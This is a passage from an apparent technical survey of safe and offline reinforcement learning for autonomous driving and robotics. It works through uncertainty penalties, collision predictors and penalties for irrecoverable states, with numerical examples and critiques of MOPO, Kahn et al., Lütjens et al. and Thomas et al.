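| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not tested | 3,819 | not tested |

The penalty made no difference on the running task, but performance on the two new tasks was much worse without it. The returns for unpenalised jumping had a standard deviation of 5,625 across six training runs, so some runs went well and others went very badly. Penalising the true error, which only a simulator can supply, did little better than the heuristics. The penalty also has limits when a task requires behaviour beyond the data. When the ant had to run at 60 degrees, it earned about the average return of the recordings, and at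 90 degrees its return was negative.

MOPO did much worse on a hopping robot than the theorem would suggest. Half of the recordings came from an expert policy, and simply imitating the data scored 112 on a scale where 100 is expert level. MOPO scored 24, less than half the score of a similar method with no penalty. The data covered the expert's behaviour well, so a sound $u$ and a successful search for the best policy should have produced something close to it. This means that $u$ was unsound, the search failed, or both.

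MOPO had the highest average score on six of the 12 benchmark datasets. It was weakest on data from a single half-trained policy, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in that data were too alike to train a model that generalises. Recordings of ordinary driving may have the same weakness, because they mostly show people staying in their lane.

### A floor under the reward

The bound limits lost return, so it protects people only as far as the reward counts harm to them. In the crossing example, passing cleanly earns 10 and a collision loses 100. Even with a perfect model, where $u$ is zero and the penalised return equals the real one, the best policy satisfies the bound but still accelerates and hits someone on one approach in a hundred.

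The floor does imply a limit on collisions, which an engineer can work out from the reward. Suppose a policy that never waits has a penalised return of 8.5 at the crossing. Its real return is then at least 8.5, and with a collision probability $p$ that means

$$10(1-p) - 100p \ge 8.5, \qquad p \le \frac{1.5}{110} \approx 1.4\% .$$

With a collision penalty of 10,000, the same floor would limit $p$ to about 0.015%. But the larger penalty also makes $c$, and therefore $\lambda$, a hundred times larger, so the same model error lowers the floor a hundred times as much. Certifying a very low collision rate this way would require an almost perfect dynamics model.

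A familiar action can also be more dangerous than an unfamiliar one. Suppose someone steps out in front of the car. Carrying straight on has a predicted reward of −20 and an uncertainty of 0.2, because the model has plenty of data on driving straight. Swerving onto an empty verge has a predicted reward of 2 and an uncertainty of 8, because the recordings contain hardly any examples of it. With $\lambda = 3$, the penalised reward is −20.6 for carrying on and −22 for swerving, so the policy carries on and hits the pedestrian because the uncertainty penalty outweighs the higher predicted reward of swerving.

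### Dense traffic

Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) applied a version of the penalty to driving before MOPO, in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*. They trained policies entirely from recordings of Interstate 80 near San Francisco. Cameras on a 30-storey building recorded 45 minutes of traffic, yielding 5,596 car trajectories. The dynamics model takes overhead images of the area around the car, its position and speed, and an acceleration and steering command, and predicts the next image, position and speed.

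The policy minimises a driving cost plus $\lambda U$, summed over the steps of a rollout. The driving cost penalises closeness to other cars and, at a fifth of the weight, overlap with lane markings. It is treated as a negative reward, with no separate limit on it. $U$ is the uncertainty of the dynamics model, which Henaff and colleagues compute by running the model with several dropout patterns and summing the variances of its outputs. The whole calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the policy based on how a small change in steering now would alter the uncertainty several steps later.

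They then rescale $U$. From each value they subtract the average uncertainty on the training data at the same number of steps ahead, divide by the standard deviation there, and replace negative results with zero:

$$U \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{U-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right).$$

A prediction with average or below-average uncertainty therefore incurs no penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each standard deviation above the average adds half a unit to the penalty. The rescaling also stops the penalty from rising merely because predictions further ahead are always less certain.

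In the test, the policy drove one car among others that replayed their recorded paths. It succeeded if it reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

| Training method | Success rate | Average distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deterministic model, no penalty | 0% | 12 m |
| Deterministic model, with penalty | 69.1% | 162 m |
| Best random model, with penalty | 74.8% | 171 m |
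| Matching recorded trajectories, deterministic model | 63.7% | 157 m |
| Constant speed and direction | 16.2% | 87 m |
| Human drivers | 100% | 209 m |

The top two rows provide the clearest evidence for the penalty in driving, since they differ only in the uncertainty term. Henaff and colleagues also reported that the unpenalised policy had a lower average predicted cost than a penalised policy (0.05 against 0.13) but much higher uncertainty (1,081 against 0.4). The unpenalised policy had found actions for which the model's predictions of excellent driving had no basis.

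Matching recorded trajectories trains the policy to stay close to what the human driver did over a whole rollout, without an uncertainty estimate. It came within six points of the penalised policy with the same model. Much of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from keeping the car near recorded behaviour. However, trajectory matching relies on the recorded drivers being good, and its success rate fell to 4.6% with a model that samples random futures.

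A 75% success rate is far too low for real roads. The other cars could not react or make room, which probably caused some collisions that real drivers would have avoided. But the test cars came from the same stretch of road as the training data, so we can infer little from the experiment about unfamiliar roads.

The policy also exploited the driving cost. The safe distance grew with speed, so the policy could lower its cost by slowing down. In some runs it slowed excessively and sped up only when another car came close. Henaff and colleagues changed the training calculation to stop this. The uncertainty penalty could not have prevented it, because a slow car is easy to predict.

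### Uncertainty about the reward

In *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the uncertain network is the one that computes the reward. The paper uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from human driving instead of having an engineer write one. Training raises the network's score for trajectories that people drove, relative to others they could have driven. In scenes unlike the recorded human driving, the network may give a dangerous trajectory a high score, and a policy trained on that score would learn to drive it.

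Each action in this system is a planned trajectory of 80 positions covering eight seconds. The software predicts the resulting states by moving the car along the plan while other road users replay their recordings. It then runs the reward network ten times on each predicted state, with different dropout patterns, and computes

$$r_t = \sum_{j=1}^{80}\big(\bar r_{t+j} - \lambda u_{t+j}\big), \qquad u_{t+j} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau} + \text{variance of the ten rewards},$$

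where $\bar r$ is the mean of the ten rewards and $\lambda$ is 1.5. The variance estimates the reward network's model uncertainty. The term $\sigma^2/\tau$ stands for aleatoric uncertainty, but Zeng and colleagues set both $\sigma$ and $\tau$ to 1, so it is the same for a quiet street and a chaotic junction. It takes 1.5 off every predicted step, or 120 off every plan. All plans have 80 steps, so this cannot change which of two plans has the higher immediate reward. It could still distort training if a collision ended an episode early, because the car would escape the deductions for the steps it never took.

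MOPO's bound covers an uncertain reward if $u$ includes the error in the reward as well as in the next state, as Yu and colleagues note. When only the reward is uncertain, subtracting $u$ with $\lambda = 1$ gives a lower bound on the return, provided $u$ is at least the absolute error of the predicted reward at every step. A variance doesn't guarantee this, because it is measured in squared units of reward. The penalty for disagreement is only 0.06 when the ten rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, but 6 when the standard deviation is 2.

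Zeng and colleagues used 10,000 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded driving, and held back 17.4% of them for the final test. The planner scored 0.81 out of 1 both when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and when simulated vehicles adjusted their speed to the car. A network of the same design trained only by imitation scored 0.36 and 0.38, respectively. PLUTO, a leading imitation planner with a rule-based safety check, scored 0.84 and 0.83, but the new planner had slightly fewer at-fault collisions with replayed traffic.

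These figures are weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because no experiment removed the penalty or varied $\lambda$. A large part of the score also came from a conventional optimiser that runs after the network proposes a plan. It generates up to 1,500 alternatives, scores them for safety and legality, and smooths the result. On the validation scenarios with replayed traffic, adding this step raised the score from 0.46 to 0.84 and cut the share of scenarios with an at-fault collision from 23% to 4%. The step took 2.6 seconds per plan on average, compared with 0.06 seconds for the network, though Zeng and colleagues expect a faster programming language to reduce this.

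### Shorter rollouts instead of lower rewards

An engineer can also leave the reward alone and stop using the dynamics model where it is unreliable. Wu and colleagues set the number of steps in each rollout to

$$k^* = k_{\text{base}} - \omega\,\sigma^2(s),$$

where $\sigma^2(s)$ is the ensemble's total variance at the starting state, $k_{\text{base}}$ is the length when the variance is zero, and $\omega$ sets how quickly the length falls. With $k_{\text{base}} = 6$ and $\omega = 10$, for example, a variance of 0.1 allows five steps and a variance of 0.5 allows one.

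The rule follows from a different bound on the same gap in return. After some algebra, the most that the real return can fall below the predicted return is $2r_{\max}C$, with

$$C = \frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma} .$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\varepsilon_m$ is the dynamics model's error per step, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that gathered the data. A longer rollout shrinks the term with $\varepsilon_\pi$, because it follows the current policy, and enlarges the term with $\varepsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.97$, the value Wu and colleagues use, $C$ is smallest at about 23 steps if $\varepsilon_m$ is half of $\varepsilon_\pi$. If the two errors are equal, a one-step rollout leaves $C$ unchanged and anything longer increases it. The straight-line rule changes the rollout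 length in the right direction but doesn't solve for the best length.

They tested it in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The policy received a 64-by-64-pixel image from a forward camera, with objects labelled by type, and controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the speed. The training road had two lanes in one direction, three stationary cars and two pedestrians who moved at random. The car gathered experience in CARLA throughout training, and rollouts provided additional training data.

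The method improved learning efficiency by 42.8% over soft actor-critic, the model-free algorithm it builds on. Wu and colleagues measured efficiency by the number of episodes needed to reach the same reward. When they fixed the rollout length instead of adapting it, only one-step rollouts beat soft actor-critic, and performance fell as rollouts grew longer. With the adaptive rule, rollouts from the car's starting position lengthened during training and settled at about six steps.

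The finished policy drove about as well as the model-free one. Both covered similar distances on the training road and on two new layouts. On an empty straight road, the model-free policy was slightly smoother, with an average sideways speed of 0.2494 against 0.2501. Shortening rollouts reduced the practice needed, but the tests gave no evidence that it made the car safer.

This is expected from how the method works. A short rollout keeps bad predictions out of the training data, but it doesn't lower the policy's reward for entering an uncertain state. If the value of overtaking estimated from experience in CARLA is 10, it stays 10 however much the networks disagree, whereas a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ would lower it to 6.4. Wu and colleagues even add a bonus to the reward for images unlike those the car has seen, to encourage exploration. In a simulator the car can explore safely, and the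 next round of data corrects the model. A policy that learns only from recordings never gets that correction, so it needs an incentive to avoid states where the model is uncertain.

MOReL, another offline method from 2020, lies between the two approaches. It ends a rollout when uncertainty crosses a threshold and penalizes the policy for ending there. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty is more flexible, because the policy can take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states if the reward justifies it. Whether that flexibility is acceptable in a car depends on what can happen during those steps.

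### Choosing the weight

The weights that researchers have used look similar, but they multiply quantities in different units.

| Source | Uncertain network | Measure of uncertainty | λ |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Yu and colleagues | dynamics | largest predicted standard deviation | 0.5 to 5 |
| Henaff and colleagues | dynamics | dropout variance, rescaled against the training data | 0.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues | reward | dropout variance plus a constant | 1.5 |

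A weight of 1.5 on the variance of a learned reward is not comparable to a weight of 1.5 on the standard deviation of a predicted position. Even with one method and one robot, the best weight changes with the data. For the simulated walker, Yu and colleagues chose weights of 1, 5, 1 and 2 for four datasets. A driving team would have to expect the best weight to change if it added recordings from a new city or retrained its ensemble.

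Henaff and colleagues rescale the uncertainty, which at least lets people interpret the weight as the reward to give up for each standard deviation above normal. An engineer can also work backwards from cases where the right decision is clear. The car behind the lorry should follow when overtaking has an uncertainty of 3.6, which requires a weight above 1.2. Suppose overtaking on a well-recorded road has an uncertainty of only 1.5, with everything else the same, and the car should overtake there. Then the weight must be below $4/1.2$, or about 3.3. A few such cases would narrow the range, provided the uncertainty estimates are consistent across scenes.

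Most researchers choose the penalty weight by trying several values. Yu and colleagues generally tried weights of 1 and 5, each with rollouts of one and five steps, and reported the combination that performed best in the simulator. That works for a simulated robot, but a car would need either a test environment more trustworthy than the learned model or trials on the road, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. The learned model's predictions aren't enough to choose the weight. In the Interstate 80 experiment, the unpenalised policy had the lower predicted cost, so an engineer relying on those predictions to choose between the two policies would have set the weight to zero and picked the one that never reached the end of the road.

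## Penalising an uncertain prediction of collision

Penalising uncertainty about the dynamics discourages every unfamiliar manoeuvre, including a swerve onto an empty verge. A narrower approach is to train a network to predict only collisions and penalise actions for which the predicted risk is high or uncertain. In Wang's obstacle test, a small network trained on past collisions identified collision states far better than disagreement about the dynamics did.

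Several methods below choose actions by minimising a planning cost, which combines progress and danger in a single sum. This differs from the cost in a CMDP, which counts only safety violations.

### Slow where the predictions disagree

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, built a collision predictor for a small drone and a radio-controlled car. It takes a camera image and a sequence of planned actions, and outputs the probability that the vehicle hits something before the sequence ends. On the car, the greyscale image is only 32 by 18 pixels and the sequence lasts two seconds. The predictor is trained on recordings of the vehicle's own runs, with each stretch labelled 1 if it contains a collision and 0 if it doesn't.

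Inside the network, the prediction starts as a score $f$, which can be any number. The logistic function $L(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns it into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of −3 becomes about 5%. Five networks, trained by bootstrapping and run with dropout, give a range of scores for the same image and actions. The planner uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate,

$$\tilde P = L\big(\text{mean of } f + \kappa \times \text{standard deviation of } f\big),$$

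and the planning cost of a sequence is

$$\text{task cost} + \tilde P \, w\, v^2 .$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $w$ is the weight given to collisions, and the task cost grows as the vehicle's speed moves away from its target. The car compares 49 candidate action sequences, carries out the first action of the one with the lowest cost, and then plans again.

Early in training, the networks' predictions differ almost everywhere, so $\tilde P$ is high and slow action sequences score best. The vehicle moves slowly and collides gently, and each collision becomes training data. As the networks come to predict consistently that a stretch of floor is clear, $\tilde P$ falls and higher speeds become worthwhile there. In an unfamiliar room, the predictions should differ again and the vehicle should slow down.

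### The same average with a different spread

Suppose a car can pass a stopped van on the left or on the right. All five networks predict a 5% chance of collision on the left. On the right, four predict 1% and one predicts 21%, so the average is also 5%. A planner that used only the average probability would rate the two sides as equally risky.

| κ | Pessimistic estimate, left | Pessimistic estimate, right |
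|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 5% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 5% | 21% |

The first row shows that averaging scores instead of probabilities makes the one high prediction count for less. Without a penalty, the right looks safer. With κ = 2, the estimate for the right happens to equal the most pessimistic network's prediction.

Kahn and colleagues work with scores rather than probabilities because the logistic function shrinks disagreement near 0 and 1. Scores of −10 and −5 are far apart, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.005% and 0.7%, differ by less than one percentage point.

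Now let the car have a target speed of 10 metres per second, with a task cost of 1 for each metre per second below it, and let $w = 0.5$. If the predictions are the same at every speed, the car minimises

$$(10 - v) + 0.5\,\tilde P\, v^2 ,$$

and the best speed is $1/\tilde P$ or 10, whichever is lower. With κ = 2, that means 10 metres per second on the left, at a cost of 2.5, and 4.8 on the right, at a cost of 7.6. The car passes on the left at full speed. If something blocks the left, it goes right at less than half speed. Should further data bring all five predictions for the right down to 1%, passing there at full speed would cost only 0.5, and the car would prefer it.

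### Crashes during training

Kahn and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated drone that had to fly past a pillar at 0.5 metres per second. With κ = 0, the drone learned to fly close to the target speed but hit the pillar at high speed while learning. Raising κ made the collisions slower, but raising it too far kept the drone from learning the task well.

To test whether any extra caution would have had the same effect, the researchers replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer. A constant of 100 made it safer, but the drone then performed its task much worse. Increasing the weight on collisions, $w$, didn't help either, perhaps because a large weight has little effect when an overconfident network predicts a collision probability near zero. These results are the best evidence that the uncertainty estimate contained information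 about the surroundings, though the only obstacle was a single pillar.

The real drone had to fly around a single obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. Its training started from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training, a pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the software recorded each takeover as a collision. Over five repetitions, κ = 2 led to substantially fewer collisions than κ = 0, especially at higher speeds. But with κ = 2 the drone took longer to approach its target speed, and its final performance fell short. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it got stuck in a poor solution, or that the uncertainty estimates were too high and made it permanently overcautious.

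The car was a one-tenth-scale model with switches on its front that registered collisions, and it was allowed to crash at its full speed of 1.2 metres per second. Each experiment included about 15 minutes of driving. With κ = 1, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with κ = 0, at comparable speeds. The final planner avoided collisions in almost 70% of runs under both settings. Each setting was tested only twice, so the 13% difference could easily be chance.

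### Pedestrians who do not give way

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) extended the method to moving obstacles. If a vehicle's network has trained only with cooperative pedestrians, it might predict no collision with one who doesn't give way. They wanted to use the network's uncertainty as a warning in such cases.

Their predictor is an ensemble of five recurrent networks, which take in a history of observations and not just the latest one. The inputs are the pedestrian's position, velocity and size, the direction of the goal, and one of 11 candidate headings. Twenty dropout samples from each network give 100 predictions per heading, and drawing a sample of 100 takes about 32 milliseconds. The planning cost, with the weights they chose, is

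$$25 \times \text{mean of } P + \kappa \times \text{variance of } P + 2 \times \text{time to goal},$$

where $P$ is the predicted collision probability and κ ends training at 200. For the car behind the van, the mean contributes 1.25 on either side. The variance on the right is 0.0064, which adds 1.28. If time is in seconds, the car would accept a detour of up to 0.64 seconds to pass on the left.

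Lütjens and colleagues point out that slowing down isn't always safe, for instance on a motorway, so their vehicle steers away from uncertain regions instead. They don't multiply the uncertainty by speed.

The weights have the odd consequence that the planner can choose a certain collision over an action on which its networks disagree. A certain collision has a penalty of 25. If a fraction $p$ of the predictions give a collision probability of 1 and the rest give 0, the penalty is $25p + 200p(1-p)$, which exceeds 25 once $p$ is above one eighth. The formula with $\tilde P$ cannot produce this result, because a probability never exceeds 1.

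κ also starts training at −50,000, which makes uncertain actions attractive, and rises steadily to 200. In a test with an obstacle close to the starting point, 80% of runs ended in a collision when κ stayed constant, and the rising κ led to a better policy. On a street, a negative κ would send an untrained vehicle towards whatever it understood least, the opposite of learning from gentle bumps.

For the main tests, Lütjens and colleagues trained the vehicle in simulation with one pedestrian who cooperated in avoiding collisions. They then corrupted the observations in four ways. The table gives the total variance over the 11 headings and compares the system's collisions with those of the same system trained with κ = 0.

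| Observation of the pedestrian | Uncertainty | Collisions compared with κ = 0 |
|---|---:|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | similar |
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.82 | fewer |
| One observation in five missing | 1.93 | similar |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | fewer |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | fewer |

With the position hidden, the networks' predictions scattered widely, and their variance averaged 0.22 per heading, close to the maximum of 0.25 for a probability. The penalty reduced collisions in three of the four cases.

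None of these four tests involves a pedestrian who behaves in a new way. When Lütjens and colleagues tested uncooperative pedestrians, the uncertainty "did not significantly increase". They offer two explanations. The behaviour may not have been unfamiliar to the networks, because cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far from the vehicle, and dropout is known to underestimate uncertainty. Under the first explanation, the networks may have generalised well enough to cope, but under the second, the method missed the case that motivated it. The reported results don't show which explanation is right.

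### Penalising the predicted danger itself

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) penalises the predicted danger but not the spread of the prediction. Its network estimates $p(s,a)$, the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a safety violation later in the run.

The obvious training method would label some state-action pairs safe and others dangerous. But it is hard to certify a pair as safe, since that means it never leads to a violation. Zhang and Guo instead train the network to distinguish pairs from runs that ended in a violation from pairs drawn from all runs, violating ones included. The ideal output of such a network is

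$$F = \frac{p}{1+p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{F}{1-F}.$$

If a quarter of a pair's occurrences come from runs that ended in a violation, the pair appears once among the violating runs for every four times it appears among all the runs. The network should therefore output $F = 1/5$, from which the formula recovers $p = 0.25$. The software limits $F$ to 0.5, which keeps $p$ from exceeding 1.

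This probability depends on the policies that collected the data. If early policies often failed to brake for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the network will predict a high $p$ at that distance, even though a better policy could stop in time. A high $p$ therefore doesn't mean that a state is irrecoverable. The published algorithm also stores only the last pair before each violation as an example of danger, so the network can warn earlier only if it generalises to the preceding states.

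The prediction changes training in two ways. The reward becomes $r - \lambda p$, where λ now weights risk instead of uncertainty, and the software ends a run early if $p$ for the next action exceeds a threshold η, which Zhang and Guo set to 0.9. They also derive how large λ must be for the best-rewarded violating run to score less than the worst-rewarded safe run of the same length:

$$\lambda > \frac{(1-\gamma^H)(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{\eta\,\gamma^T(1-\gamma^{H-T})} .$$

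$H$ is the length of the violating run, and $T$ is the number of steps before the risk passes η. The estimate of $T$ assumes that risk rises linearly until the violation. With γ = 0.99 and a risk that starts at zero, λ must be at least 12 times the range of the reward for a run of 20 steps. For a run of 1,000 steps, the minimum is about 15,000 times the range, because the penalty comes late and discounting shrinks it. The derivation also counts a penalty for every step after the risk passes η, whereas the algorithm is designed to stop the run at that point.

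Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots, not on vehicles, and counted a fall as a violation. They trained each robot three times for a million steps and plotted return against the number of violations. Two older methods that learn without a dynamics model had much lower returns and more violations. SMBPO, which penalises violations predicted by a dynamics model, did slightly better on two robots and worse on the other two. Zhang and Guo did not test the penalty and the early stopping separately, so either could account for most of the gain.

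### Predicted risk and uncertainty about it

A network might predict a 50% chance of danger because it was trained on a million similar pedestrians, half of whom stepped into the road. It might also predict 50% when it was trained on no similar pedestrians at all. The predicted probability is the same, but the model is far more uncertain in the second case. Distinguishing the two requires a measure of model uncertainty, such as the spread of predictions across an ensemble.

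Grabowsky and colleagues later described Zhang and Guo's prediction as "an uncertainty estimate" and discussed it alongside Kahn and colleagues' collision predictor. Both make a policy more cautious, but they fail differently. For a scene unlike anything in training, a single classifier can output a probability near zero, so there is neither a penalty nor an early stop. Kahn and colleagues raised this objection to learned safety predictors in general.

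Systems that check a prediction against a threshold have the same problem. *SARAD* (2026) describes a driving system in which one language model chooses manoeuvres and a smaller one gives each manoeuvre a collision score between 0 and 1. Fixed rules take over if the score is too high. If the predictor reported the average, a system with a 10% threshold would approve both ways round the van, including the one that a fifth of the networks rate as four times as dangerous as the other.

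But risk and uncertainty often rise together. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 driving episodes into ten groups by the driving agents' dropout uncertainty. The share that failed, by colliding, leaving the road or not reaching the destination, rose from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain. A curve fitted to convert uncertainty into a probability of failure predicted failure rates on new maps with an average error of 1.4 percentage points. This link is much stronger than the one Wang found between disagreement and collisions. About 85% of the most uncertain episodes still succeeded, so a planner that treated uncertainty as danger would be needlessly cautious in most of them.

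### Where the collisions come from

A collision predictor needs examples of collisions. *BADGR* (2020), which describes a navigation robot that learns from its own experience, states that the robot must be able to experience collisions before it can learn to avoid them. But *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that even large studies of everyday driving, with millions of recorded miles, contain few crashes and near-crashes. It proposes learning from comparisons between moments instead of from a risk score for each one.

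Learning from gentle collisions is one answer, but it suits toy cars better than real ones, which can't be allowed to hit pedestrians even at low speed. What the vehicle learns at low speed may also not carry over to higher speeds. A car can easily stop for an obstacle 5 metres ahead at 2 metres per second, but not at 10. The predictor has to extrapolate from low speeds to high ones, and the method depends on the predictor's uncertainty being high when it does so.

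Other researchers have accepted the crashes. *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017) describes a large dataset of real drone crashes, gathered for this purpose. *DevGRU* (2026) reports running a navigation robot without its collision predictor while a person recorded every collision. The researchers collected about 10,000 samples this way and computed the path the robot should have taken in each one.

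In *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction*, Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues (2022) trained a drone's collision predictor on about 1.5 million examples from simulation, where crashes harm nobody, and then flew the drone through cluttered corridors and 110 metres of a mine. Their planner adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted collision cost, discards every option that is much worse than the safest, and only then considers the goal, so it accepts only a limited amount of extra risk to make progress. In a simulated test with new obstacles and a badly wrong speed reading, it crashed in 10 of 20 flights, while a version that ignored uncertainty crashed in all 20. The test changed the obstacles and the speed reading together, and the planner accounts for uncertainty in both the network and the speed, so the result doesn't show how much accounting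 for the network's uncertainty helped. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) reuses the predictor and widens the safety margin around obstacles in training, so that near misses count against a path too.

For driving, *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) trains its collision predictor on rollouts from the policy and a world model. This requires no real crashes, but the predictor picks up the world model's errors. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, it will learn to rate cutting in as safe.

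People can also intervene before a serious accident. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) predicts when a human supervisor will take control of a pavement robot. The supervisor intervened when the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to, which gave 1,926 examples in 17.4 kilometres. On new pavements, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between interventions, compared with 13.4 metres for a policy that imitated the data. Test drivers of autonomous cars already produce records of interventions. However, the planner uses only the predicted probability of an intervention and does not penalise uncertainty in that prediction.

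*Recovery RL* (2020) learns where violations happen from data collected before policy training, and switches to a separate recovery policy when a violation is likely. The data collected beforehand still has to include violations.

Because collisions are rare, researchers often show them to the network more often than they occur. The drone's training data had almost equal numbers of examples with and without a collision, and half of the examples in each of the pavement robot's training batches ended in an intervention. This inflates the predicted probabilities. If 1% of recorded stretches end in a collision but half of the training examples do, the predicted odds are 99 times too high, and a true risk of 1% comes out as 50%. Actions still rank in the right order of danger, but the engineer needs to divide the odds by 99 before weighing that danger against lost time or comparing it with a threshold.

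## Penalising trajectories that lead to unsafe states

A collision predictor learns from the outcomes of past policies, so it can fail to distinguish a state with no escape from one that early policies handled badly. A dynamics model can separate the two, at least in principle, because the software can use it to simulate other actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) predict safety violations a few steps ahead and heavily penalise the trajectories that lead to them. They also derive how large the penalty has to be.

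### States with no way out

As before, the engineer supplies only the test for violations and does not have to list the irrecoverable states. Listing them would require knowing the dynamics, which the software still has to learn.

A car that travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared and cannot steer needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 24 metres ahead, the car has not hit anyone yet, but the state is irrecoverable because even full braking ends in a collision. At 26 metres the state is still safe, but another tenth of a second at the same speed brings the car 2 metres closer and makes the state irrecoverable.

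In a small problem without randomness, software could find every irrecoverable state by working backwards. It would mark the violations, then mark each state from which every action leads to a marked state, and repeat the second step until there were no new states to mark. Positions and speeds on a road vary continuously, so there is no finite list of states to mark. Thomas and colleagues instead choose the reward so that learned values rank safe actions above unsafe ones.

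This approach assumes that every irrecoverable state soon leads to a violation, within at most $H^*$ steps, whatever the vehicle does. Full braking delays the car's impact longest, but the car still crashes within 2.5 seconds, so $H^*$ is 25 at ten decisions a second and 125 at fifty. A lorry that starts down a long mountain road with failing brakes may be in an irrecoverable state minutes before it crashes, so its $H^*$ would be much larger.

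### How large the penalty must be

In the modified problem, the car earns ordinary rewards, between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, until it commits a violation. After that it stays in the violating state forever and receives $-C$ at every step.

Suppose the car is in a safe state and one of its actions leads to an unsafe state. At best, that action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalties begin, so its value is at most

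$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma} .$$

A safe action leaves the car able to avoid violations forever. Even if it earns the lowest reward at every step, that is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action always has the higher value if the first expression is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ and solving for $C$ gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max} .$$

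For rewards between 0 and 1, this simplifies to $C > 1/\gamma^{H^*} - 1$. The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and adds an icy road, where the same car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared and needs ten seconds to stop.

| Road | Decisions per second | $H^*$ | $C$ must exceed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dry | 10 | 25 | 0.29 |
| Dry | 50 | 125 | 2.51 |
| Icy | 10 | 100 | 1.73 |
| Icy | 50 | 500 | 151 |

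After a crash, the car receives a penalty of $C = 0.29$ at every step, forever. At the moment of impact, the discounted sum of these penalties is $-C/(1-\gamma)$, or about $-29$. By comparison, the discounted sum for a car that received the top reward of 1 at every step forever would be 100.

$C$ rises with more frequent decisions, even though the road is no more dangerous, because applying the same $\gamma$ to shorter steps discounts future rewards faster. At ten decisions a second, a reward one second ahead keeps 90% of its value, compared with 61% at fifty. If the engineer raises $\gamma$ to 0.998 for the faster controller, the threshold for a dry road falls back to about 0.28.

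The published proof also has an off-by-one error. It counts $H^*$ from the unsafe action, whereas the assumption counts it from the irrecoverable state that the action leads to. With $H^*+1$ in the formula, the thresholds for a dry road become 0.30 and 2.55, so a small margin is enough to allow for the error.

At the pedestrian crossing, a perfectly trained policy accepted a 1% risk because the time saved outweighed the expected penalty. The formula for $C$ rules out such a trade, but only because this problem is deterministic, so each action either makes a violation certain or leaves a way to avoid one forever. The guarantee also requires the policy to be optimal and the dynamics to be known exactly.

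*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the $H^*$ argument to learning from fixed datasets. It uses the argument to set a ceiling, and training pushes value estimates for unsafe actions below it. Estimates for actions unlike those in the dataset must also stay below it, so a swerve onto an empty verge could be valued as low as a crash if the dataset contains few swerves.

### Worst cases in an uncertain model

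To allow for errors in the dynamics model, Thomas and colleagues let it predict a set of possible next states, $\hat T(s,a)$. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. This condition is much stricter than statistical calibration.

The software then values each action by the worst state in its set:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\ \max_{a'}\ \underline{Q}(s',a') ,$$

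where $\tilde r$ is the reward with the penalty included. It assumes the worst about what happens next, but also that the car will respond as well as it can. Each round of updates shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so the values converge to a single solution. If the model is calibrated, these values never exceed the true ones, because the true next state is among the candidates for the worst.

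The theorem holds because, with a large enough $C$, every unsafe action has a true value below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ and a pessimistic value no higher than its true value. So if some action in the current state has a pessimistic value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest pessimistic value must be safe.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is zero. Suppose the car is 40 metres from a pedestrian at the kerb, and the set of next states includes him standing, walking and running. Braking stops the car 15 metres short of him in all three cases and never earns a negative reward, so the condition holds and the car will choose a safe action.

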